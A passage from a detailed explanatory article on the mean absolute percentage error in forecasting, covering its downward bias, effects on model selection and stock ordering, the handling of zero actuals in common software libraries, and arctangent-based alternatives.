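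I think the popular explanation persists because errors above 100% and strongly lowered forecasts tend to appear together. An over-forecast has an error above 100% only when the forecast is more than double the actual, and outcomes that far apart also have very different weights. According to Kolassa's answer, the bias becomes serious when the distribution is skewed, or when it is symmetric but its spread is large relative to its mean. Both conditions are better guides to the size of the problem than the 100% ceiling on under-forecast errors.

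### Who made which claim

The statistician Rob Hyndman has traced the history of the argument twice, in *Errors on percentage errors* on his blog, Hyndsight, and later in *Errors on Percentage Errors* (2025) for Foresight. When he wrote the blog post, the earliest statement he knew of was by the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong, who wrote in 1985 that MAPE "has a bias favoring estimates that are below the actual values". Armstrong may have meant the low optimum, as "favoring" suggests, or the ceiling, or both. His wording doesn't quite fit the low optimum, because the optimal forecast is low compared with the mean or median of the distribution and can easily turn out to be above the actual value.

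In the 1992 paper, Armstrong and Collopy made both claims without connecting them. They illustrated the heavier penalty on high forecasts by noting that their percentage errors have no upper limit. A few paragraphs later, they recommended using the median percentage error instead of the mean, partly because this reduces "the bias in favor of low forecasts". The die example supports this. Its median APE is lowest for a forecast of 3.75, slightly above the average roll, because the median ignores how large the error on a roll of 1 is.

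The swap of actual and forecast entered the discussion a year later, when Makridakis (1993) wrote in *Accuracy measures* that equal errors result in a greater APE above the actual than below it. In his example, an actual of 150 with a forecast of 100 gives an APE of 33%, and an actual of 100 with a forecast of 150 gives 50%. The arithmetic is correct, but the example doesn't support his claim because it changes the actual. For any single actual, equal errors above and below it give the same APE.

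Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, argued against the critics that MAPE is symmetric on a percentage scale, since forecasts of 90 and 110 both give an error of 10% when the actual is 100. They mainly criticised the "symmetric" MAPE that Armstrong and Makridakis had each proposed as a remedy, which gives those two forecasts different errors. Hyndman notes that Anne Koehler made the same argument in a 2001 commentary on the M3 forecasting competition, without mentioning Goodwin and Lawton.

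Hyndman and Koehler (2006) later reversed the direction of the asymmetry in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. They defined the error as the actual minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low, but then said that MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily. Hyndman corrects this on his blog, Hyndsight, and suggests that he and Koehler were probably thinking of a forecast that is too large as a positive error. The slip is easy to make because many forecasters do subtract the actual from the forecast. The terms "over-forecast" and "under-forecast" avoid the ambiguity.

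Hyndman writes in the blog post that he doesn't find the debate particularly useful, because whether symmetry matters, and whether to measure it in percentages or in units, depends on the problem. This seems right for the asymmetries that come from swapping the forecast and the actual or from holding the actual fixed, since neither determines what number a forecaster should report. It doesn't apply to the low optimum, which changes the forecasts.

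Other papers address the low optimum directly. McKenzie (2011), in *Mean absolute percentage error and bias in economic forecasting*, built a simple theoretical model in which forecasters bias their predictions downwards because their loss depends on the APE. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* says that MAPE systematically selects methods that predict too low, and that practitioners generally don't know this. If so, they remain unaware of the form of asymmetry that has practical consequences, despite decades of argument about the subject.

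It is less clear whether human forecasters exploit the low optimum. In an opinion piece, *The Mythical Influence of Metric Asymmetry* (Foresight, 2025), Patrick Bower doubts that they deliberately game the measure and argues that other factors influence them far more. Some evidence in the same issue supports his view. Paul Goodwin describes an analysis of about 147,000 company demand forecasts, in which people's adjustments to the computer's forecasts significantly reduced accuracy, especially when they raised the forecast. He attributes many adjustments to office politics, which often leads people to forecast what the organisation wants to happen. That pressure works against MAPE's incentive to forecast low. However, the analysis was not designed to test Bower's claim, and a company's staff could feel both pressures at once. Forecasting software that is set to minimise MAPE will produce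 the low forecast without any such motive.

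## Models fitted or chosen by MAPE, and whether their low forecasts are a mistake

A company that fits every model by squared error can still end up with low forecasts if it then keeps the model with the lowest MAPE. Choosing this way favours models that happen to forecast low, and their advantage grows as outcomes become more uncertain.

### How often the wrong model wins

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, used simulated data, where the right model is known, to test how often choosing by MAPE leads to that model. The errors were multiplicative, which means that each value was multiplied by a random factor and the scatter grew with the level, as it does for most sales data. MAPE was a far worse guide to the right model than the measure Tofallis proposes, which uses the logarithm of forecast divided by actual.

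A short calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose each actual is a typical value multiplied by a lognormal factor with median 1 and spread σ. One model forecasts the typical value exactly, a second is always 20% too low, and a third is always 40% too low. Their expected MAPEs are:

| σ | Correct model | 20% too low | 40% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 19.7% | 39.7% |
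| 0.3 | 24.7% | 25.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.5 | 43.4% | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| 1 | 112.6% | 91.9% | 76.2% |

When the outcomes are fairly predictable, the correct model has a much lower MAPE than the other two. At σ = 0.3 its MAPE is only slightly lower, and at σ = 0.5 it is higher than both of the others, including the model whose forecasts are 40% too low.

With more data, an analyst who selects by MAPE is more likely to choose the wrong model. At σ = 0.5, the model that is 20% too low has a lower MAPE than the correct one in roughly 74% of samples of 10 observations, 93% of samples of 50 and 98% of samples of 100.

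### Estimating the cost of software

The same problem arose in software engineering, where researchers who compare methods for estimating software project effort call MAPE the mean magnitude of relative error, or MMRE. Foss, Stensrud and colleagues (2003), in *A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE*, described it as probably the most widely used criterion in their field and showed by simulation that it "does not always select the best model". The 2002 working paper of the same title left out "always" and called the field's results on prediction models over the previous 15 to 25 years unreliable, whereas the published paper says that the findings cast some doubt on such studies.

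The milder wording is more accurate, because choosing by MAPE gives the right model when relative errors are small. It fails when they are very large, as they often are in software estimation.

Shepperd and MacDonell (2012), in *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation*, illustrate the problem with two projects. One was estimated at 100 units of effort and took 10, and the other was estimated at 10 and took 100. The absolute error is 90 both times, but the percentage errors are 900% and 90%. They infer that MMRE favours methods that under-estimate. The inference is right, but the example can't establish it because it swaps the forecast and the actual value, as Makridakis's did. They also note the irony that software projects already suffer from over-optimistic estimates.

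Their reanalysis of published results is more informative. Shepperd and MacDonell compared each method with random guessing, which takes the actual effort of another project, drawn at random from the same data, as the estimate. They repeated the guessing 1,000 times. The results for 16 telecoms projects were:

| Method | MMRE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation by analogy | 99% | 331.6 |
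| Regression to the mean | 84% | 291.6 |
| Random guessing (median run) | 86.2% | 283.0 |

Regression to the mean is slightly better than guessing by MMRE but slightly worse by absolute error. With 16 projects, neither difference means much, but a researcher who looked only at MMRE could have reported that the method beat guessing. Shepperd and MacDonell conclude from the absolute errors that neither method was predicting in any meaningful sense.

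They also re-examined a 1997 comparison on 18 telecoms projects, in which estimation by analogy had scored better than regression on MMRE. A statistical test on the errors themselves favoured regression instead. They chose the studies they re-examined as illustrations, and Shepperd had contributed to all of them, so these cases don't show how common such reversals are.

Dropping MMRE would not have settled the field's disagreements. In *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd simulated a typical comparison between a machine-learning model and a regression model. They found that several accuracy measures did not consistently identify the better model. They blamed the whole procedure, which combined a single data sample, an accuracy measure and cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the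 rest). Despite the criticism, MAPE is still one of the two predominant ways to judge models that predict how fast a given software configuration will run, according to *Accuracy Can Lie* (2025), a paper on tuning software settings.

### Small places and large places

The choice of measure matters just as much when one set of forecasts covers places of very different sizes. In *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, Coleman (2025) constructed three sets of population predictions for the same six areas. The upper part of the table shows how many people each prediction was off by.

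| Actual population | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 850 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 170 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| **MAPE** | 2% | 2.5% | 1.97% |
| **MAE** | 554 | 278 | 687 |
| **Webster–Saint-Laguë loss** | 11.1 | 2.9 | 18.2 |

The last row averages (x − y)²/y, a loss that Coleman takes from the mathematics of sharing out seats in a legislature. This loss and the MAE both rank the three scenarios in the opposite order to MAPE.

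Scenario 2 halves every error except the one for the smallest area, which grows from 2 people to 10. Under MAPE, those eight extra people outweigh an improvement of 1,660 people everywhere else. A government that allocates money by population would find this absurd, but a charity that runs one clinic in each area, whatever its size, might not. Coleman accepts that accuracy is subjective in this sense and that no measure is ideal for everyone.

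The Webster–Saint-Laguë loss is a sensible way to compare large and small areas because it gives large ones more weight, but it still rewards low forecasts for each area. It is squared error weighted by 1/y, so the best forecast is the mean of the same reweighted distribution whose median minimises MAPE. That mean is 1/E(1/Y), the harmonic mean of Y. For the bakery it is 19.7 orders, compared with 10 under MAPE and 38 under squared error.

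### Training a network on a tilted MAPE

An organisation that wants to keep MAPE can adjust it. Oreshkin, Dudek and colleagues (2020), in *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting*, trained a neural network on a version they call pinball-MAPE. It has a setting τ between 0 and 1, and the penalty for one forecast is

2τ × (y − x)/y if the forecast is too low

2(1 − τ) × (x − y)/y if the forecast is too high

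At τ = 0.5 both lines reduce to the ordinary APE. At τ = 0.8, a forecast that is too low is penalised four times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The loss still includes the weight 1/y, so the best forecast is the τ-quantile of the reweighted distribution, the value with a share τ of the reweighted probability below it. At τ = 0.5 that is the (−1)-median.

Raising τ above 0.5 can therefore cancel the downward pull of MAPE, but the correct setting depends on how uncertain the outcome is. For a lognormal outcome, setting τ to Φ(σ) raises the forecast to the median, and setting it to Φ(1.5σ) raises it to the mean, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

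| σ | τ that gives the median | τ that gives the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

A retailer that used one τ for thousands of products would overcorrect the predictable ones and undercorrect the rest.

Oreshkin and colleagues needed to lower their forecasts instead of raising them. They forecast monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries a year ahead, using 2013 to choose their settings and 2014 as the test. They picked τ = 0.35, which pushes forecasts down, because it gave the least bias in 2013. All eleven models in their comparison forecast too high on average in the test year, their network by 0.34% and the other ten by between 1.04% and 3.12%. The network also had the lowest MAPE, 3.78%, against 4.37% for the next best model.

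The study shows that the adjustment works, but it is not evidence that MAPE produces low forecasts. Errors this small would make the effect hard to see anyway. If they were lognormal, the MAPE-optimal forecast would be only about 0.3% below the mean.

The researchers did not report test results for plain MAPE. They compared pinball-MAPE with the ordinary pinball loss, which tilts the absolute error in the same way but doesn't divide by the actual value. The ordinary version had a MAPE of 4.01% and forecast 0.80% too high. The difference is unlikely to be luck, because they built 100 versions of the network for each loss, and the worst result with pinball-MAPE (3.85%) was better than the best with the ordinary loss (3.96%). The cause is less clear, because dividing by the actual value lowers the forecasts but also stops the largest countries from dominating the training. Average demand in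 Germany was more than 100 times that in Montenegro.

### What happens to totals

Low forecasts for single products do more harm when someone adds them up, because random errors partly cancel in a total but a downward bias shared by all the products does not.

For the two uncorrelated gamma products in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, the separate MAPE-optimal forecasts add up to about half of the MAPE-optimal forecast of the total. For a shop with 100 such products, average total sales are 200 and the MAPE-optimal forecast of the total is 198.7, but the products' individual MAPE-optimal forecasts add up to only 69.3. A planner who uses that sum will expect the warehouse to ship about a third of what the shop sells on average, even though each product's forecast is optimal under MAPE.

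Forecasters don't expect high quantiles to add up. The 95% quantile of total demand is almost always lower than the sum of the sites' 95% quantiles, because demand is rarely very high at every site on the same day. According to the paper, MAPE-optimal forecasts are no different, and requiring them to add up makes no sense.

A retailer could still choose the forecasts with the lowest expected MAPE among those that add up. The paper says this is possible, but calls it a sign of "a deep confusion about what we want". If the retailer gives all three forecasts equal weight, this method gives 0.87 for each of the two products and 1.74 for the total, well below the average total of 4.

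### Is the low forecast a mistake?

The usual case against MAPE is a short argument. Users want the mean, MAPE elicits something lower, and so MAPE misleads them.

For sales data, the claim that MAPE elicits something lower than the mean is nearly always true.

The claim that users want the mean is harder to defend. A finance department that adds up product forecasts needs means, because only means reliably add up. A manager who asks what a typical month will look like may have the median in mind, and a buyer deciding how much to order usually needs some other quantile. But a critic of MAPE only needs to show that users want something other than the (−1)-median, and they probably do if they have never heard of it.

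Whether MAPE misleads anyone also depends on what they know. A planner who knows that a forecast minimises MAPE can convert it to the mean, for example by multiplying it by exp(1.5σ²) if the outcome is lognormal. The harm comes when a planner who has never heard of the bias takes the forecast at face value. *Error measures* says that the incentive to forecast low does not necessarily invalidate MAPE, but that users should keep it in mind.

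### When percentage error is the real cost

The (−1)-median may be the right forecast for some users. If a miss costs money in proportion to the percentage error, the forecast that minimises MAPE also minimises the expected cost, and reporting the mean would be a mistake. De Myttenaere and colleagues suggest that relative errors matter in finance, where people often measure gains and losses in relative terms, and in pricing, where customers may react more to relative differences than to absolute ones.

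Investors measure their returns against the price they paid, but MAPE divides by the later price, which weakens the financial case for MAPE. Suppose a share costs 100 today, an analyst forecasts 120 and the price falls to 80. The forecast return was 20% and the actual return was −20%, a miss of 40 percentage points, but the APE is 50%. Dividing by today's price instead would scale every possible error by the same constant, so the best forecast would be the ordinary median.

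MAPE suits pricing better, since a seller who charges x when the right price was y may well lose something like |x − y|/y. But a price 10% too high would have to lose the seller as much as one 10% too low, which is doubtful, because a high price can lose the whole sale while a low one loses only part of the margin.

Low forecasts are most clearly justified in artificial cases, where the forecaster is rewarded for a low MAPE, such as a contest scored by MAPE or a job with a bonus that depends on it. Even then, the employer's own losses usually aren't proportional to the percentage error.

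Coleman describes a way to find out what a user's costs are. An analyst shows the user a series of pairs, each an error and an actual value, and asks how acceptable each one is, from 0% for completely unacceptable to 100% for completely accurate. The gap between the rating and 100 is the loss. A regression then estimates p and q in the formula

loss = |x − y|^p × y^q

With p = 1 and q = −1 this is the APE, and with q = 0 it is the absolute error (p = 1) or the squared error (p = 2). The sum p + q reflects how the user compares the same percentage error in large and small places. If the sum is zero, a 2% error is equally bad in a town of 1,000 people and in a city of 100,000. If it is positive, the error in the city is worse, which Coleman considers desirable.

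The same questions would work in a business. A manager could ask whether missing by 20 units on a product that sells 100 is as bad as missing by 2,000 on a product that sells 10,000. If both products earn similar profits per unit, few managers would say yes, and MAPE does not suit those who say no. The rating method assumes that forecasts above and below the actual are equally bad. Coleman also warns that a forecaster could choose the parameters to make their own forecasts look good, so the ratings should come from somebody with no stake in the result.

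### How large the gap is

A user who wants the mean may still lose little by relying on MAPE, because the gap between the mean and the forecast that minimises MAPE shrinks quickly as outcomes become more predictable. For lognormal outcomes, the lowest achievable MAPE is 2Φ(σ) − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the log outcome. A company whose forecasts already minimise MAPE can therefore calculate σ from its reported MAPE, then use σ to calculate how far its forecasts fall below the mean.

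| Lowest achievable MAPE | How far the MAPE-optimal forecast is below the mean |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 40% | 34% |

The choice between MAPE and squared error hardly matters for national electricity demand, where percentage errors are small. It starts to matter at a MAPE of 20%, and at 40% the forecasts that minimise MAPE are a third too low. The same company can have a MAPE of 5% for its national sales and 40% for one product in one shop.

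Even a 2% shortfall adds up if it recurs in every monthly forecast for a year, whereas random errors of 2% partly cancel.

### Ordering stock

*Error measures* suggests judging forecasts by the results of the decisions they lead to, such as whether a company has less surplus stock and fewer shortages. This is a good test for MAPE because a shop can state the costs of a bad order in money.

Suppose a shop orders a product once per period, before it knows the demand, and can't keep leftovers. Each missing unit costs it s in lost profit, and each leftover unit costs it h. Adding one more unit to the order saves s if demand is higher than the order and wastes h if it isn't. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as the expected saving is larger, so the best order is the point where

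P(Y ≤ order) = s / (s + h)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller of newspapers that are worthless the next day. The best order is a quantile of demand, and only the two costs determine which one. If a missing unit costs 6 and a leftover unit costs 4, the best order is the 60th percentile.

For the gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, the MAPE-optimal forecast is about the 15th percentile. Ordering that amount would be correct only if a leftover unit cost about five and a half times as much as a unit of unmet demand. The next table gives the expected cost per period of ordering the amount given by each forecast, for three sets of costs.

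| Cost of a missing unit / a leftover unit | Best order | Cost at best order | Cost at MAPE optimum (0.69) | Cost at median (1.68) | Cost at mean (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 1 | 3.89 | 3.09 | 12.16 | 6.55 | 5.41 |
| 6 / 4 | 2.02 | 5.41 | 8.24 | 5.58 | 5.41 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.53 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 3.97 | 5.41 |

When shortages are expensive, ordering the MAPE-optimal forecast costs about four times as much as the best order. When leftovers are very expensive, the MAPE-optimal forecast is almost ideal and the mean is the worst of the three forecasts. The mean is close to ideal in the middle row, but only because the 60th percentile happens to be near it. These results are evidence against the claim that users want the mean, as well as against MAPE. A shop that knows its two costs should use neither, and can instead minimise the ordinary pinball loss with τ = s/(s + h), which gives the quantile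 it needs.

Another drawback of MAPE is that its optimal forecast falls at a different percentile of demand for different products. For lognormal demand, it is at the 46th percentile when σ is 0.1, the 31st when σ is 0.5 and the 16th when σ is 1. A shop that ordered these quantities would run out of its least predictable products most often. If shortages cost more than leftovers, it should hold the most extra stock of those products.

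Many companies order the forecast plus a safety stock, often a multiple of the RMSE of past forecasts, which partly offsets a low forecast. Suppose the shop wants to meet demand in 90% of periods and adds 1.28 times the RMSE, the multiple that a normal distribution would require. If it forecasts the mean of the gamma distribution, the RMSE is 1.41, the order is 3.81 and the shop meets demand in 89% of periods. If it uses the MAPE-optimal forecast, the RMSE rises to 1.93 because it now includes the bias. The larger safety stock makes up for about half of the gap between the two forecasts, so the order is 3.16 and the shop meets demand in 82% of periods.

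## Zero and near-zero actuals

The bakery expects at least 10 orders in any month, so it can always divide by the actual. Many shops can't, because their slower products sell nothing for weeks at a time, a pattern forecasters call intermittent demand.

The percentage error is undefined when the actual is exactly zero. When the actual is small but positive, that one case can outweigh all the others in the average. If outcomes close to zero are likely enough, the expected MAPE of every positive forecast is infinite.

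### Actuals of exactly zero

If a product sells nothing in a week and the forecast was 3, the APE is 3/0, which is undefined. If the forecast was also 0, the APE is 0/0, which is undefined even though the forecast was perfect. One week with zero sales therefore makes the MAPE for the whole year undefined.

Hyndman and Koehler encountered this problem in real data. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, they tried many measures on three series, and only one, which divides errors by those of a naive forecast on past data, gave usable values for all three. They stressed that the series were "not degenerate or unusual", since demand data often contain zeros and many other series contain negative values.

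*Foundation or Formula?* includes a simulated product that sells in only 30% of periods, and scores each forecast over 12 periods. The chance that all 12 contain a sale is 0.3¹², or about one in two million, so MAPE, which is undefined when any actual is zero, is useless for that product. The researchers also adjusted two other simulated processes before forecasting to keep the values well above zero, so that percentage errors would exist.

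De Myttenaere and colleagues define APE for zero actuals by treating any non-zero number divided by zero as infinite, and 0/0 as 1. A forecast of zero then has an APE of 100% whatever the actual is. If there is any chance of a zero actual, every other forecast has an infinite expected APE, so zero minimises expected APE.

### Small actuals

Suppose a forecast misses by 10 units in each of five weeks, and the shop sells 100, 80, 120, 90 and 1 units. The percentage errors are 10%, 12.5%, 8.3%, 11.1% and 1,000%. The MAPE is 208%, and the last week accounts for 96% of it. Without that week, the MAPE would be 10.5%. All five percentage errors are defined, so software will calculate the MAPE without a warning.

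*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) makes the same point with bicycle rentals in Seoul. An error of about 14 bicycles may be minor at a busy hour, but the quiet hours dominate the percentage error. (The paper gives its average MAPE as 3.4872%, which would be an excellent score. The figure may be a ratio, in which case the MAPE was 349%.)

MAPE gives the low points of a seasonal series more weight than the peaks. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir object that the peaks may be what matters, as with electricity demand, while errors at the low points may be just noise (*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, 2022).

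### Infinite expected errors

When the actual y is much smaller than the forecast x, the APE is roughly x/y. The expected APE of a positive forecast is therefore finite only if the expected value of 1/y is finite.

De Myttenaere and colleagues prove an exact condition. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into strips, the first from 1/2 to 1, the second from 1/3 to 1/2, and the k-th from 1/(k+1) to 1/k. In the k-th strip, 1/y lies between k and k+1. The expected APE is finite if an outcome of exactly zero has no probability and the sum

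Σ k × P(Y is in the k-th strip)

is finite. (Negative outcomes, if there are any, must pass the same test.)

If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the k-th strip has probability 1/(k(k+1)), and the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. If the probability of an outcome below ε is ε² instead of ε, the terms shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. Roughly speaking, the density has to fall to zero as the outcome approaches zero. The lognormal distribution and the gamma distribution with shape 2 meet this condition, but the exponential distribution doesn't.

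When the condition fails, zero is the only forecast with a finite expected MAPE. De Myttenaere and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Hewamalage and colleagues report regularly coming across papers at leading AI conferences in which researchers use MAPE on series in that range because they assume it is a generic measure of forecast error.

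The average percentage error in a sample is finite unless an actual is exactly zero, so this problem is easy to miss. When it occurs, the average keeps growing with the sample instead of settling, and it jumps whenever an even smaller actual arrives.

### Three forecasters and a volatile asset

Gneiting shows how badly this can mislead with a simulation of a volatile asset. The asset's daily value is the square of a normally distributed variable with mean zero, whose variance σ² changes from day to day. Its expected value on any day is σ², and its long-run average is 1. Three forecasters each make 100,000 one-day-ahead forecasts. The statistician knows σ² and forecasts it, the optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

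| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean APE (1 = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |
| Best forecast for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The pessimist knows nothing about the asset, yet the pessimist's mean APE is about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. Nearly all of the total APE comes from a few days on which the asset was worth almost nothing. On such a day the APE is about x/y, where x is the forecast and y is the actual value, so it is proportional to the forecast. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, so the optimist's mean APE is also about 100 times as high.

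More data would not help. The probability that the square of a normal variable falls below ε is proportional to √ε, so the smallest of n values is typically of the order of 1/n². That one value adds of the order of n² to the total APE and n to the average. With 200,000 forecasts instead of 100,000, all three scores would typically be about twice as high.

The last row shows a fourth forecaster, who chooses the best forecast for each measure. For the APE, that forecast is 10⁻¹⁰, which scores 100%. Gneiting writes that the smaller the positive forecast, the smaller the expected APE. Strictly, the expected APE is infinite for every positive forecast, but the average APE over any observed sample falls as the forecast shrinks.

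The pessimist also has a lower mean absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, but for a different reason. Forecasting the median, which for this asset is 0.455σ², minimises expected absolute error. The statistician forecasts the mean, which is more than twice as high and above the actual on 68% of days. The pessimist's forecasts are far below the median, but this gives almost the same error, since a forecast of zero would have a mean absolute error of 1, the asset's average value. Forecasting the median gives 0.86. On squared error the statistician does much better than the pessimist.

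### Each repair changes the best forecast

Suppose demand for a product is 0, 1, 2 or 5 units, with probabilities of 20%, 25%, 25% and 30%. Its mean is 2.25 and its median is 2. The APE is undefined when demand is 0, so a company that wants to report a MAPE must choose a way to handle the zeros. The table compares three common methods.

| Repair | Best forecast | MAPE of the best forecast | MAPE of a forecast of 2 |
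|---|---|---|---|
| Drop periods with zero demand | 1 | 46% | 54% |
| Divide by 1 if demand is below 1 | 1 | 57% | 83% |
| Add 0.0000001 to the denominator | 0 | 80% | 400,000,000% |

All three results follow from the weights p/y. Dropping the zeros leaves weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06 on demands of 1, 2 and 5, so a demand of 1 has more than half the total weight and is the weighted median. Dividing by at least 1 gives a demand of 0 a weight of 0.2, and the weighted median is still 1. With a tiny constant, a demand of 0 has a weight of 2,000,000, so the other demands have no effect on the forecast.

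Dropping the zeros is common, partly because some software does it without telling the user. Kolassa objects that this treats the forecast as irrelevant when nothing sold. *Error measures* adds that a company planning production will care a great deal whether that forecast was 100 or 1,000.

Dropping the zeros can reverse MAPE's usual downward bias. If the chance of zero demand rises from 20% to 90% and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the mean falls to 0.28 and the median to 0. With the zeros dropped, the best forecast no longer depends on how often the product sells, so it is still 1, more than three times the mean.

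Researchers who drop cases use different cutoffs. *Hopformer* (2026), a paper on a forecasting model, drops only actuals of exactly zero, so the problem of small actuals remains. It computes each measure on the cases where that measure is defined, so its MAPE and its other scores can cover different data. *AirQualityBench* (2026), a benchmark for air quality forecasts, drops every actual below 0.1 in the original units. The effect of that rule depends on the unit, since 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre equals 100 micrograms per cubic metre.

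When dividing by a minimum value, the choice of minimum affects which forecast is best, and the analyst who chooses it probably doesn't realise this. For the product in the table, the best forecast is 0 if the minimum is below about 0.46, 1 if it is between 0.46 and 3.33, and 2 if it is higher. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026) divides by the actual or by ε, whichever is larger, and describes ε only as a small positive constant.

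Zeros also cause problems for other well-known measures. The symmetric MAPE gives an error of 200% for any positive forecast when the actual is zero, and a forecast of zero minimises absolute error, scaled or not, once more than half the periods have no sales.

*How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact* (Kolassa, 2023), a reply to Tichy's case against MAPE, argues that the way forecasting is evolving makes the consequences of MAPE's known faults more serious. The level of detail matters because a company that forecasts each product by shop and day will have far more zero actuals than one that forecasts monthly totals.

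### What common software does

Forecasters often rely on their software's rule for zero actuals, which differs between packages. The documentation of *sklearn.metrics.mean_absolute_percentage_error*, from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, has an example with actuals of 1, 0, 2.4 and 7 and forecasts of 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 8. The next table gives the MAPE of these four forecasts under different rules.

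| Treatment of the zero | MAPE |
|---|---|
| Divide by about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ % |
| Divide by 10⁻⁷ | 25,000,009% |
| Drop the case | 11.4% |
| Divide by 1 | 11.1% |

The first row is the result in scikit-learn, which deliberately returns a huge number instead of infinity. The number is too large to be mistaken for a real score. TorchMetrics' *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE)* does the same and takes its constant from scikit-learn.

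The second row is the rule in Keras, a library for building neural networks, where *tf.keras.losses.MAPE* divides by the actual or by 10⁻⁷, whichever is larger. In the example for *tf.keras.metrics.MeanAbsolutePercentageError*, three of four forecasts are perfect and the fourth is 1 when the actual is 0, which gives a MAPE of 250,000,000%. The rule is more dangerous in the loss than in the metric, because a network trained with this loss on data with zeros will learn mainly to forecast zero.

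LightGBM, a popular library for models built from decision trees, uses the last rule. It divides by 1 whenever the actual is between −1 and 1, both when it fits a model and when it reports the MAPE. In a GitHub discussion, michael135 (2020) asked about the warning "Met 'abs(label) < 1', will convert them to '1'" ("label" means the actual). One maintainer answered that MAPE is unstable for small actuals and that the rule also avoids division by zero. Another said that LightGBM should not emphasise large errors on small labels, and acknowledged that this conflicts with MAPE's design. The user had no zeros, and had chosen MAPE because a miss of 0.1 matters more when the actual is 0.5 than when it is 5. Under LightGBM's rule, the miss at 0.5 counts five times as much as the miss at 5, instead of ten times.

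The rule also makes the measure depend on the unit. If the bakery records its orders in hundreds, its possible outcomes are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. LightGBM then divides every error by 1, which turns MAPE into absolute error, and the best forecast is the median of 20 orders instead of 10. Rescaling data to lie between 0 and 1 before fitting has the same effect. The maintainers' workaround is to multiply the actuals by 10 or 100 before fitting and divide the forecasts by the same factor afterwards.

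sktin (2025), in *Behavior of the MAPE objective when the target follows an exponential distribution*, reported another difficulty, that LightGBM's MAPE setting did not seem to minimise MAPE on 10,000 simulated values. All of them were above 1, so the minimum of 1 can't be the cause. The exponential distribution fails the condition for a finite expected MAPE, though, and the best constant forecast for such a sample is somewhere around 1% of its mean. That would be an awkward target for any fitting algorithm.

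EvalML, another machine-learning library, raises an error if the inputs contain a zero. This is inconvenient, but it forces the analyst to decide how to score a forecast when actual sales are zero.

### An angle instead of a ratio

The mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE), which dates from 2016, keeps the division but limits the result. For each forecast the penalty is

arctan(|x − y| / y)

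In a right-angled triangle whose base is the actual and whose height is the absolute error, the APE is the slope of the long side, and the arctangent converts that slope into an angle. As the actual shrinks towards zero, the slope grows without limit, but the angle never exceeds 90 degrees, or π/2 ≈ 1.57 in radians, which the formula uses. The two measures almost agree for small errors, with an APE of 10% becoming 0.0997, but 100% becomes 0.785 and 1,000% becomes 1.47.

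MAAPE resembles a MAPE with every error above 100% capped, and it changes the best forecast in a similar way. For the fair die, the best forecast rises from 2 under MAPE to 3 under MAAPE, and for the bakery it stays at 10. The low bias is smaller in some cases but doesn't go away.

Hewamalage and colleagues point out that when the actual is zero, MAAPE gives the maximum penalty to every forecast except zero, however close, and is undefined if the forecast is also zero. If a correct zero counts as no error, then for the product that sells 0, 1, 2 or 5 units, the expected penalty is 0.628 for a forecast of 0 and 0.632 for a forecast of 1, but 0.94 for a forecast of 0.01, which a planner would round to zero.

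Limiting the penalty also weakens the incentive to correct very bad forecasts. Reducing an error from 1,000% to 900% lowers the penalty by 0.011, while reducing one from 100% to zero lowers it by 0.785. The largest percentage errors therefore have almost no influence on an algorithm that improves a model in small steps.

Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios, in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling* (2025), tried to fix this in two steps. They first squared the ratio inside the arctangent, which removes the sharp corner at zero error that can make fitting unstable. They say that the forecast that minimises this version also minimises MAAPE, which is true for a single known outcome but not for an uncertain one. For the die, the best forecast is 3 under MAAPE and about 1.7 under the squared version.

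Their second step adds the same penalty measured from the top of the range. If b is the lowest possible value and B the highest, their loss, SMASPE, is

arctan[((x − y)/(y − b))²] + arctan[((x − y)/(B − y))²]

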